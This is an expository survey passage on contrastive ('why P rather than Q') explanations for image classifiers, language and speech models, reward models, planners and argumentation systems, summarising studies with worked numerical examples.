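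This study therefore provides little evidence about foils that closely resemble the fact. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that a dentist and a psychologist are very different, and that tests with hundreds of similar labels could give different results. Work on images suggests they would. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, show a photo of a screwdriver for which the plain maps for "screwdriver" and "syringe" are almost identical, while the contrastive maps highlight the handle for one and the shaft for the other. When Prabhushankar and colleagues compared "bull mastiff" with each of the other 999 ImageNet classes, most of the maps showed the dog's face, as the plain map did, but the map for "boxer", a similar breed, focused on the snout.

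The foil may also be a different object in the same picture. In a photo of a cello and a guitar, a contrast between the two mostly shows where each instrument is. Xie and colleagues found that the contrast between "cello" and "violin", two labels for the same object, highlighted the bottom of the body for the cello and the middle of the strings for the violin.

In the 2025 reproduction, a later test with many similar classes, the benefit depended on how close the second species' probability was to the first's. On images where the second species had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions left the top species with nearly the same share for both maps, 0.981 for the plain map and 0.979 for the weighted one. Eriksson and colleagues add that a contrast can still be useful in such cases, such as when the network is confidently wrong and someone asks why it did not choose the correct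 class. The weighted map is poorly suited to this question. If the fact has a probability of 0.99 and the correct class 0.001, the correct class gets a weight of only 0.1, and the other classes get the remaining 0.9. The score difference always gives the foil a weight of 1, however low its probability.

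## Language and speech models

A language model writes text one *token* at a time. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark, and at each step the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It is therefore a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, and a non-contrastive explanation of one token has to cover everything that ruled out the others.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An attribution of the logit for "barking" alone usually gives the most weight to the last word, "from". This is accurate but uninformative, because English grammar requires a verb ending in "-ing" after "from", which rules out almost the whole vocabulary but leaves "crying" and "walking". The word "dog" favours "barking" when the foil is "crying",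 while "stop" does so when the foil is "walking", because people usually want to stop something unpleasant.

### Three formulas and a user study

Yin and Neubig adapt three existing methods. The model represents the i-th input token by a list of numbers, its *embedding* xᵢ. Let q(y) be the model's score for token y, let q₋ᵢ(y) be the score after setting xᵢ to zero, and let gᵢ be the gradient of q(fact) − q(foil) with respect to xᵢ. The contrastive attribution of token i is then one of these:

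- **Gradient norm:** the sum of the absolute values in gᵢ
- **Gradient × input:** gᵢ · xᵢ
- **Erasure:** [q(fact) − q(foil)] − [q₋ᵢ(fact) − q₋ᵢ(foil)]

Suppose "barking" scores 12 and "crying" scores 10. If erasing "from" lowers the scores to 6 and 4.5, then "from" has a plain attribution of 6 for "barking" but a contrastive attribution of 0.5. If erasing "dog" lowers them to 9 and 9.5, then "dog" has a plain attribution of 3 and a contrastive attribution of 2.5. The gradient norm has no sign, so it can't show which of the two outputs a word favours. Erasure measures a real change in the output, but it replaces the word's embedding with zeros, which the model would never receive as a word.

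Yin and Neubig tested the formulas on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the correct word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". For both GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, contrastive attributions generally ranked the deciding word higher than plain attributions did, especially when it was far from the predicted word. Plain attributions did not always do better than random numbers. The test assumes that the model relies on the same word that determines the answer grammatically.

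They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students gave 4,000 answers, 800 for each type of explanation. GPT-2 had chosen the correct word in half of the cases, so the students could not infer its preference just from knowing which word was correct.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
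|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input, plain | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, plain | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrastive versions led to 13 and 12 more correct guesses out of 800 than the plain ones. These gains are small, though Yin and Neubig report that they are statistically significant after accounting for differences between participants and word pairs. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when people most need an explanation, the students did little better than a coin toss. The contrastive version of erasure also raised the share of explanations rated useful by 18 percentage points, far more than it raised accuracy.

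Different foils can produce similar explanations. Yin and Neubig computed attributions for common words against 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils with similar attributions. One group for the fact "he" consisted of female pronouns, and one for "man" contained inanimate nouns such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass". The explanation of why the model wrote "he" rather than "she" would therefore be much the same with "her" as the foil.

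### Dividing the score difference by layer

The formulas above treat the network as a single function. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, instead follow the score difference through the layers of a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer has an attention block, which copies information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the *residual stream*. The final total determines the logits, so

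fact's logit − foil's logit = sum over all added pieces of (piece · u)

where u is the fact's output weights minus the foil's, the same direction that Jacovi and colleagues used for classifiers. An attention block's output is itself a sum with one term per earlier position, so the program can also divide its contribution by position.

Earlier layers mix information between words, so a position in a middle layer no longer represents only its own word. Ferrando and colleagues therefore estimate how much each word contributes to each position. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 to the logit. Subtracting the word's contribution to the foil's logit, calculated the same way, gives its contrastive attribution.

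On grammar tests like those of Yin and Neubig, this method ranked the deciding word higher than gradients or erasure did. Accounting for the mixing helped most when that word was far away. However, the method assumes that words mix in fixed proportions. It also divides only the attention blocks' contributions among the words, so the words' shares do not add up to the whole score difference when the MLPs contribute.

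### Explaining real failures

Grammar tests come with a fact and a foil that differ by one word, whereas a wrong answer to a real task may run to hundreds of tokens. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied such failures in open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Find the first wrong token.** Four large language models each propose the token at which the answer leaves a correct path. People check the cases where at least two agree.
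2. **Choose the foil.** Among the model's ten most likely tokens at that point, take the highest-ranked one that restores a correct continuation. If there is none, try the top ten of a larger related model, and then choose by hand.
3. **Check the gap.** Keep the case only if the wrong token's logit exceeds the foil's by more than 1, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic alone can shift the difference by up to about 0.5.
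4. **Propagate relevance.** Pass the score difference back to the input with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. Ignore special markers such as the one that starts the text, because they absorb a lot of relevance whatever the text is about.
5. **Build a graph.** Compute how much relevance flows between each position in one layer and each position in the next. Drop the weakest links and keep only paths that lead to the final prediction.

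Most failures did not get past the first three steps.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable pairs | Excluded for lack of a valid foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks with software tools | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

On EvalPlus, another 43.3% dropped out because no first wrong token could be identified. The results therefore cover only failures that one different token would have repaired, which excludes problems the model cannot solve at all. Relaxing the rule might not change the maps much. When Tan and colleagues tried three other pairs for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten most important input tokens stayed the same.

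In one usable case, the user wanted a travel plan without commas, but the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The foil was "and". In the heatmap, the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma, though it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B. Tan and colleagues call the smaller model's error underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. The diagnosis depends on a person's view of which words should have mattered.

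In another case, the model should have opened a pair of angle brackets but wrote "First". The heatmap showed strong evidence for the brackets, yet "First" led by 5.25. In the graph, support for the brackets rose sharply at layer 16, but layers 18, 20 and 23 then added more support for "First". The graph shows where the decision was made, but not why those layers favoured "First".

Input heatmaps alone revealed a pattern in most of the usable cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. Many MATH failures stayed unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model had to continue "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" and chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining such an error requires tracing the calculation through individual neurons, whereas their graph adds up everything at a position. Whether a case counts as explained is also partly a matter of judgement. At first, two annotators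 agreed on this for only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 88% of a set of EvalPlus cases.

To check the heatmaps, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-ranked input tokens of 60 failures one after another until the model no longer predicted the wrong token. With AttnLRP, this took 1.7 tokens on average and always succeeded. A similar propagation method took 2.0, and plain gradients took 3.7 and failed in 3.3% of cases. But the test counted *any* new prediction as a success. Masking "from" in the dog example might also replace "barking", perhaps with a word that isn't a verb. A test of a contrastive explanation should count only the cases in which the foil becomes the new prediction.

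Applying the same fact and foil to several models answers one of Miller's bi-factual questions, such as why the small model chose the comma when the large one did not. On the IFEval failures that larger models corrected, the instruction, the task description and the answer so far all came to favour the foil as model size increased. On the failures that larger models did not correct, the maps hardly changed with size.

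### What long inputs cost

The GAIA2 inputs averaged 12,374 tokens. Attributing a score difference to all of them takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Erasure takes one forward pass for the full input and one for each erased token, or 12,375 in total. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, erasure takes about 4,000 times as much compute. In a model that processes tokens from left to right, the program can reuse the computation for everything before the erased token, which cuts the compute for erasure roughly in half.

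The gap in computation between erasure and the gradient methods narrows as the number of foils grows, because every forward pass returns the logits of the whole vocabulary. Erasure therefore needs no extra passes for a second foil, while the gradient methods need another backward pass.

The graph takes more computation than the heatmap. Without shortcuts, it needs a backward pass for every position in every layer. Tan and colleagues process several positions at once, and on a 252-token input, batches of 16 cut the time from 1.26 seconds to 0.09. The gain shrinks for longer inputs. At 1,508 tokens, batches of eight cut the time from 6.23 seconds to 2.67, and batches of 16 were slower than batches of eight. For 12,374 tokens, batches of eight would still require about 1,550 passes per pair of layers before any pruning.

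### Foils longer than one token

Suppose the lender's language model writes "We cannot approve your loan", and the applicant's foil is "We are pleased to approve your loan". The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The natural score difference is therefore

log p(fact) − log p(foil)

where each term is a sum over the tokens of that sequence. For a single token, this equals the difference between the logits, because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator. Once the sequences diverge, their later tokens have different denominators, so the program has to use log-probabilities. Shared tokens before the divergence, such as "We", cancel exactly.

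Tan and colleagues use a method that needs less computation, explaining only the *first point of divergence*, here "cannot" against "are". This works if the first different token determines the decision, but "are" could also lead to "We are sorry". If "cannot" has a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.3, the log-ratio at this point is 0.69. If "pleased" then has a probability of only 0.1, the log-ratio rises to 3.0, and most of it comes from a token that this method ignores. Two answers can also diverge first in wording unrelated to the decision.

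Comparing whole sequences by probability favours shorter ones, because each additional token can only lower the probability. *Length normalisation* adjusts for this by taking the n-th root of the probability of a sequence of n tokens, but it can reverse the ranking. For example, a foil of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each has a joint probability of 0.25, which ranks below a one-token fact with 0.4. After normalisation, the foil's value is 0.5 and it ranks above the fact, so the program would be explaining a ranking that differs from the model's own.

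Another error arises when one word is a prefix of the other. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that translated "student" into Italian as the feminine *studentessa*, built from the tokens "studente" and "ssa". Multiplying the token probabilities gave 0.899 for *studentessa* and 0.908 for the masculine *studente*. The masculine form can never score lower this way, because its probability includes every case in which "ssa" follows. Multiplying by the probability that a new word comes next corrects this and lowers *studente* to 0.004. Such reversals occurred fewer than ten times in the paper's data, so the correction made no significant difference to the overall flip rates, but it matters to someone asking about one of those words.

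### Speech

Conti and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a recording lead a speech translator to choose a feminine or a masculine word. If a speaker says "I was curious", an Italian translation needs *curiosa* or *curioso*. Their program divides the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, into small regions. It makes 20,000 copies of the spectrogram, masks about half of the regions in each at random, and records how the probabilities of the two words change.

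They compare two ways of scoring a change. The *difference scorer* subtracts the foil's loss of probability from the fact's. The *relative scorer* measures the fall in p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)), the fact's share from the section on heatmaps. The numbers below are invented to show how the two scorers differ.

| | p(fact) | p(foil) | Difference scorer | Relative scorer | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
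| Nothing masked | 0.9 | 0.001 | – | – | – |
| Region A masked | 0.45 | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Region B masked | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 3.05 |

Region A might contain the sounds of "curious". Masking it halves both probabilities and does not affect the choice of gender, but the difference scorer ranks A far above B. This happens because the scorer subtracts probabilities and the foil's is tiny. The last column, which subtracts log-probabilities, does not have this problem.

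On English-to-French translations, maps from the difference scorer had a correlation of 0.93 with plain maps, compared with 0.33 for the relative scorer. Conti and colleagues then deleted the highest-ranked regions and measured *coverage*, the share of cases in which the model still produced one of the two words. Coverage fell below 20% after they deleted 2% of the input using the difference scorer, but was still above 30% after they deleted 20% of the input using the relative scorer.

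Among the covered cases, deleting the top 5% switched more than 70% of feminine words to masculine. The flip rate from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model may use the masculine by default, rather than in response to any sound that could be deleted. Other models they tested were more balanced. The flip rate excludes uncovered cases, so if half of the words remain covered, a rate of 70% means that only 35% of all words changed gender.

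### Reading and replacing internal states

The *logit lens* multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the model's output weights, as though it were the final hidden state, to see which tokens score highest. In *Contrastive Projection* (2026), Tuomi applies this to the difference between the hidden states of two prompts. In the model Phi-2, the states for "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" each mostly yield common words such as "not" and "more". Subtracting the second state from the first yields "fried", "crispy" and "delicious", and the reverse subtraction yields "grooming" and "Paw".

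This too is a bi-factual comparison, but of two prompts rather than two outputs. The prompts have to match closely. Writing "the" instead of "The" at the start of one moved the first food word at layer 20 from rank 3 to rank 12. The same distinction also doesn't always yield the same tokens. Five networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave almost entirely different ones, with an overlap of 0.08 among the top ten. Tuomi selected the published examples from several hundred readings.

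A difference that can be read from a model's internal state does not necessarily affect its output. Tuomi split the hot-dog contrast into edibility, resemblance to a pet, and temperature, all of which were clearly present in layer 20. He then moved the cold-dog state towards the hot-dog state along these directions and measured the share of food words among the food and animal words the model predicted next. Increasing edibility alone raised this share from 0 to 0.03, and reducing the resemblance to a pet alone raised it to 0.01, but making both changes raised it to 0.98. Changing temperature had no effect. An attribution that scores each direction separately would not show that the switch to food words requires both changes.

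*Activation patching* tests causes directly. The program runs two prompts, copies one hidden state from the second run into the first, and continues the first run. It can then measure the effect on the score difference, D. If D is 4 for the first prompt, −2 for the second and 1 after the patch, the patched state accounts for (4 − 1) / (4 − (−2)) = half of the gap. The shares from several patches need not add up to one, for the same reason as in Tuomi's experiment.

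Tuomi patched the model's states and tracked the probability of food words. At layer 2, replacing the state at "dog" removed food words from the predictions, while replacing the state at "was" had little effect. At layer 20 the reverse was true, so the information had moved from "dog" to "was" between those layers. Testing every position takes one run per position and layer, or over 12,000 runs per layer for an average GAIA2 input. A faster approximation multiplies the difference between the two prompts' states by the gradient of D, which covers all positions with one backward pass.

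Tan and colleagues built graphs by propagation partly because a suitable second prompt is often hard to construct for real failures. Another kind of attribution graph, which can also begin from D, uses *transcoders*, networks trained to imitate parts of the model with features that are easier to interpret. Tan and colleagues note that such graphs give finer detail but usually handle only short prompts, and that each model needs its own transcoders.

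### When the model returns only text

To explain a model that returns only its answers, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, search for the smallest edit to a prompt x₀ that changes the answer enough:

minimise f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, answer to x₀, answer to x) ≥ δ

Here f counts the edits, and g is a scoring function that the user chooses, which can measure how strongly the new answer contradicts the old one or how much less helpful it is than the old one. In one example, a model declined to take sides on a question about "right-wing conservatism" but gave the opposite answer when the prompt said only "conservatism".

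The simpler of the two algorithms splits the prompt into n pieces. It masks each piece in turn, has another model fill the gap, and submits the n edited prompts to the model being explained. If none changes the answer enough, it keeps the best edit and repeats the search on the remaining pieces. This takes up to n(n + 1)/2 queries. If each piece is a word, that is 210 queries for a 20-word prompt and over 500,000 for a 1,000-word prompt. The second algorithm, CELL, limits the number of queries in advance. It tries new edits alongside variations of earlier ones, and uses most of its queries on the most promising.

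Neither scoring function tests for a particular foil. If the foil is an approval, for example, an answer that contradicts the applicant's rejection could still be a referral. To test for a given foil, g would have to measure whether the new answer has the same meaning as the foil. A model trained to compare sentences can estimate this, with some errors. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also notes that a language model can answer the same input differently on different runs. An answer that changes after an edit might have changed anyway, so the program should run the original and edited prompts several times each and compare how often the foil appears.

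*Reward models* are easier because they have a natural foil. They score responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train language models. If a reward model scores response A above response B, the foil is the opposite ranking. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, use a language model to rewrite each response once for each of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity. The rewrites make A worse and B better. A rewrite that reverses the ranking is a counterfactual, while one that leaves it unchanged is a *semifactual* and shows a change to which the ranking is robust.

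In Jiang and colleagues' example about exam advice, making the preferred response vague lowered its score, but it still scored higher than the alternative. Making it encourage cheating reversed the preference. Repeating this over many pairs shows how often changing each attribute reverses the preference. However, it is hard to change only one attribute. A vaguer response may also be shorter, and the paper cites earlier evidence that reward models favour long answers. Comparing each edit with one that changes only the length would help to separate the effect of the attribute from that of length.

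### Asking the model itself

The method that takes the least work is to ask the model why it gave P rather than Q. The answer may sound convincing without being true. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its predictions, without access to information about how it made those predictions, so introspection is unlikely. It adds that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate.

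One can still check the explanation against the model's behaviour. Suppose a language model acts as the loan officer and approves incomes above 4. Asked what would have led to approval, it could answer "an income of 10", which is correct but tells the applicant little. If it answers "an income of 3.5", the change is small but the model would still reject the applicant. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found this trade-off in practice. Models tended to propose changes so large that they trivially worked, and when the changes had to be minimal, they were less likely to alter the decision. The models did not try to predict their own response to the changed input unless prompted, and prompting them to do so did not significantly improve the results.

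*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a less demanding test and reaches a more favourable result. An observer sees the model's answer to a question, with or without its explanation, and predicts its answer to a similar question. Seeing the explanations improved the predictions. The two findings are compatible because "Her income is too low" helps an observer predict that an income of 2 leads to rejection and one of 10 to approval, even if the model can't identify the income at which its decision changes.

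*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* also measures how much the edited words overlap with the words people marked as evidence. As with heatmaps, such agreement is separate from faithfulness. If a model rejects applicants because of their postcode and its explanation cites the postcode, that explanation is faithful even though no person would have marked the postcode as evidence.

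When a question names a foil, the edited input should go to the model in a new conversation, so that the model cannot match its answer to its earlier explanation. A different model's explanation of the same decision is a useful control for the observer test. If it helps the observer just as much, the benefit comes from general knowledge about loans rather than from the model's account of itself.

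## Planners and rule-based reasoners

A *planner* is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Its input lists the facts that hold at the start, the facts that must hold at the end, and the available actions, each with preconditions, effects and a cost. People usually question part of a plan, for example by asking why the van didn't use the bridge, or why it went to the school before the hospital. They rarely have a complete alternative in mind, so the foil is a property that many plans may share. The usual method is to require that property and plan again.

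For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues collected 168 questions from 15 people who looked at plans for three tasks. About 90% of the questions contrasted a choice in the plan with an alternative. In 75, people asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out, and in 35, why it used one action rather than another at a certain point.

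### Planning again with the foil enforced

A van has to take one parcel to a school and another to a hospital. A tunnel and a bridge both lead from the depot to the school, and the hospital is 3 minutes further on. The planner's best plan uses the tunnel and takes 10 minutes. The dispatcher asks why the van doesn't use the bridge. The method of Krarup and colleagues answers in five steps:

1. **Constraint.** Turn the question into a condition on plans, here that the van crosses the bridge at least once.
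2. **Compilation.** Write the condition into the planning model. Add a fact, "bridge crossed", that is false at the start and becomes true when the van crosses. Then add this fact to the goal.
3. **Replanning.** Run the same planner on the changed model.
4. **Validation.** Check that the new plan also works in the original model.
5. **Comparison.** Show the two plans side by side and highlight the differences.

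| Step | Original plan | Plan with the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Load the parcels | 1 | 1 |
| Buy a toll pass | – | 2 |
| Drive to the school | 4 (tunnel) | 6 (bridge) |
| Unload | 1 | 1 |
| Drive to the hospital | 3 | 3 |
| Unload | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 14 |

The bridge adds 4 minutes, 2 for the toll pass and 2 for the longer drive. The other steps take the same time in both plans, so they don't belong in the explanation.

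Other foils need similar changes to the model. To forbid the tunnel, the program adds a fact "tunnel unused" that is true at the start, has the action of driving through the tunnel delete that fact, and requires the fact in the goal. To put A before B, it makes "A done" a precondition of B. The result is always an ordinary planning model, so the dispatcher can keep using the planner she trusts and add more constraints one question at a time.

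A planner only has to satisfy the constraint as written, which may not be what the asker meant. In a warehouse example from Krarup and colleagues, two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets to shelves. In the original plan, Jerry unloads both pallets. When the foil required him to unload the second pallet before the first, the planner gave the first pallet to Tom. This satisfied the constraint because Jerry no longer unloaded the first pallet at all. To rule this out, the constraint must also require Jerry to unload both pallets.

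An enforced action can also be pointless. To explain why Tom didn't set up shelf 4, the planner added that action to a plan that was otherwise much the same, which raised the total time from 20.0 to 23.0 minutes. Krarup and colleagues then tried a stricter version in which the action must contribute to a goal through a chain of effects. In the resulting plan, which took 29.0 minutes, Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and picked it up again. Ruling out every such detour would require a further search.

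The exact wording of the foil can determine whether any plan satisfies it. Another question was why Tom set up shelf 6 instead of loading the second pallet at that point. If the program keeps the plan up to then and swaps the two actions, no plan reaches the goal, because both robots are carrying pallets, no shelf is ready, and a robot can't set up a shelf while carrying something. But if Tom may load that pallet at any time, a 23.5-minute plan reaches the goal.

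### Run times and imperfect planners

Answering each question can take as long as solving the original planning problem. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for classical planning, in which actions have no durations and the model has no numeric variables. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in their size, however long it takes. It includes every level of the polynomial hierarchy. Krarup and colleagues note that planning with durations is harder (EXPSPACE-complete in general), and that numeric variables make the problem undecidable.

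Enforcing a foil usually made little difference to planning time. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 problems from planning competitions and gave the planner 3 minutes for each question (6 minutes for one hard problem). On every problem, the median increase in planning time was under 4 seconds. Individual questions took anywhere from 245 seconds less than the original problem to 117 seconds more. The planner ran out of time on 86 questions, including 30 of the 120 that asked it to leave out an action. It didn't prove any of these impossible, so the asker can't tell whether the foil is impossible or just hard to plan for. When the researchers added constraints one after another, the planner still found a plan for 20 of 30 problems after twelve constraints.

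Many planners return the best plan they can find in the time available, which distorts the comparison. With the bridge enforced, a planner might send the van to the hospital first and then back to the school, which takes 17 minutes. The explanation would then attribute 7 extra minutes to the bridge, when it adds only 4. If the original plan had contained that detour instead, it would have taken 13 minutes, and the bridge would seem to add only 1. Some planners can also prove a lower limit on how long a plan must take, which makes it possible to bound the bridge's effect. If 10 minutes is the proven optimum for the original task and no bridge plan can take less than 12, a 17-minute bridge plan shows that the bridge adds between 2 and 7 minutes.

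Enforcing a foil sometimes produces a better plan than the one the planner originally found. In the competition problems, one constraint shortened a plan of 256 time units by 85.

Krarup and colleagues also gave the warehouse plan to 20 people. Half saw the old and new plans with differences and costs highlighted, and half saw them without highlighting. On a five-point scale of satisfaction with the explanations, the median answer was 4 in the first group and 3 in the second. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁷ is too small for the reported t-value of 5.57 with ten people in each group, so the test probably treated each person's answers to different items as independent. The study didn't test whether people understood the plan. Several participants wanted to know the reason behind a choice, which the highlighting doesn't always show. For example, forbidding one of Tom's moves made the plan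 3.5 minutes longer because he would otherwise have blocked Jerry's way, but the user had to work out that reason from the two lists of actions.

### When no plan satisfies the foil

Suppose the van has only 12 minutes and the dispatcher also wants it to refuel, which takes 3 minutes. She now has four goals: use the bridge, refuel, deliver to the school and deliver to the hospital. The van doesn't have time for any three of them. It has time for any two except using the bridge and delivering to the hospital, which together take 13 minutes.

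Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, answer "why doesn't the plan achieve A?" with the goals that A would exclude. The program looks for *minimal conflicts*, sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. The van has three:

- bridge, hospital
- refuel, school, hospital
- refuel, school, bridge

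To answer a question about the bridge, the program finds each conflict that consists of the bridge and goals the current plan achieves, then removes the bridge from it. If the plan includes serving the school and the hospital, the program answers that using the bridge would mean giving up the hospital. If the plan includes refueling and serving the school, it answers that the dispatcher would have to give up either refueling or the school.

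A *minimal correction* is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, where removing only some of them would not be enough. The minimal corrections are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, and AXps and CXps are related in the same way. The dispatcher can relax the time limit instead of dropping a goal. With 13 minutes, the van can use the bridge and reach the hospital, and with 14 it can use the bridge and make both deliveries.

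A conflict is more informative than a new plan because it covers every plan within the limit. It is also harder to establish, because the program has to prove that no plan exists, and failing to find one before time runs out doesn't prove that. The program may also have many sets of goals to check, since four goals have 16 subsets and 19 have over 500,000. It can skip many of them, because adding goals to an impossible set never makes it possible. A foil reduces the number further. If the plan serves the school and the hospital, only four sets contain the bridge and no other unachieved goal. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues found that computing all conflicts was reasonably feasible on adapted competition problems, and that answering a single question was much more efficient. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) introduced far faster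 algorithms and allowed goals about the order of events.

Goals in this sense can be any property of a plan. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a delivery task with eleven such properties and ten minimal conflicts. In one, keeping the red truck off a certain road means two packages can't travel in the same truck.

If the foil is a list of actions that no plan can include in full, the user may still be able to keep part of it. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning interface that searches the list's subsets. It can start from the empty set and look for combinations that cause a conflict, or start from the full list and look for the largest subsets that some plan can include. The user picks one of these largest subsets, and the planner builds a plan around it. Checking each subset requires solving a separate planning problem.

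More recent work puts a language model between the user and the planner. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the language model translates questions and answers, while conventional algorithms compute the plans and conflicts. In a test of the system, 131 people planned a family's afternoon from 19 goals with 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. One group typed questions or chose suggested ones, and the other used fixed question templates. The first group found the explanations more helpful, but its plans averaged 20.8 points out of a possible 27, against 20.5 for the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

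The language model correctly identified both the type and the subject of 91 out of 100 sampled questions. It also summarises the computed conflicts in ordinary language, but Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure how accurately. They had also switched off the part of the system that turns new wishes into formal goals, so the study did not test foils outside the 19 goals.

### When the asker is wrong about the task

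So far, the program's answers have been based on the planner's own model, but the dispatcher may understand the task differently. Suppose she believes that crossing the bridge takes 3 minutes and requires no pass. She would then expect the bridge plan to take 9 minutes, so the planner's choice of the tunnel would look like a mistake to her.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced *model reconciliation* for such cases in 2017. The program compares the planner's model with the asker's and looks for the fewest corrections to the asker's model that make the planner's plan the best one in it. The dispatcher will put the bridge plan at 11 minutes if she learns about the pass, or at 12 if she learns the true crossing time instead. Either correction is enough to make the tunnel the better route in her model. If she also thinks that each unloading takes 2 minutes instead of 1, the program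 can leave that error uncorrected, because it adds the same amount to both plans. But after the shortest answer, she will think the bridge plan takes only 1 or 2 minutes longer than the tunnel plan, when it actually takes 4 minutes longer.

When the foil is given, the program only has to check that, in the corrected model, the best plan with the foil has a higher cost than the planner's plan. Each check still takes a planning run, so it helps to try small sets of corrections first.

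The main obstacle is that the program needs a model of what the user believes. Krarup and colleagues don't assume it has one, and instead let the user add constraints until the plan makes sense to her or she rejects it. But constraints can only remove plans, so they can represent the belief that a road is closed but not the belief in a shortcut that doesn't exist. In the dispatcher's case, planning again might be enough, because the new plan includes buying a toll pass, which reveals her error.

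### Rules and arguments

A rule-based system draws conclusions from if-then rules, so its explanation can cite the rules that applied. In *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024) generate such explanations for automated homes and offices. Most of their method is for guessing the foil, but the final step also works when the user names it. If one action occurred instead of another, that step uses a template to state the conditions of the rule that fired.

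A template that explains a decision by listing the conditions of the rule behind it covers only what supports the fact. In one example, a rule turns on the air conditioning if the room is above 25°C, someone is in it and it is summer. Another rule turns on a fan under the first two conditions. If someone asks why the air conditioning came on rather than the fan, the template lists all three conditions, although the first two support the fan just as much and the third doesn't explain why the fan stayed off. A contrastive answer also has to include what blocked the foil, here the fan.

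Systems based on *formal argumentation* represent such blocking explicitly. They contain a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. In the most cautious version, the system first accepts all arguments that nothing attacks. It then accepts any argument if every attacker is itself attacked by an accepted argument, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The Dutch police use argumentation systems for high-volume tasks, such as helping to identify fraudulent online shops.

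Suppose the lender uses such a system and it contains these arguments about an applicant:

- **R:** Reject her, because her debt is high.
- **E:** Her debt doesn't count, because it is a student loan.
- **X:** Her student certificate has expired.
- **A:** Approve her, because her income is sufficient.
- **L:** She lives abroad, which rules out approval.

X attacks E, E attacks R, and both R and L attack A. If the system accepts neither R nor A, it refers the applicant. Nothing attacks X or L, so the system accepts both. X defeats E, the only attacker of R, so the system also accepts R and rejects her.

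*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) compares two lists of arguments. The first contains the accepted arguments that defend the fact, here only X. The second contains the arguments that attack the foil, directly or indirectly, and that the accepted arguments don't counter. These are R, L and X, which attacks A indirectly by defeating E. The contrastive explanation consists of the arguments on both lists. Here that is X, so the system rejected the applicant rather than approving her because her certificate had expired.

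This answer is short and relevant, but it omits L. If the applicant renews her certificate, E defeats R and the system no longer rejects her, but L still blocks approval, so the system refers her. An explanation meant to help her get approved should also include the parts of the second list that would block approval on their own. The intersection can also be empty. If her debt were not a student loan, nothing would attack R, so R would need no defenders and the first list would be empty, although R would still block approval.

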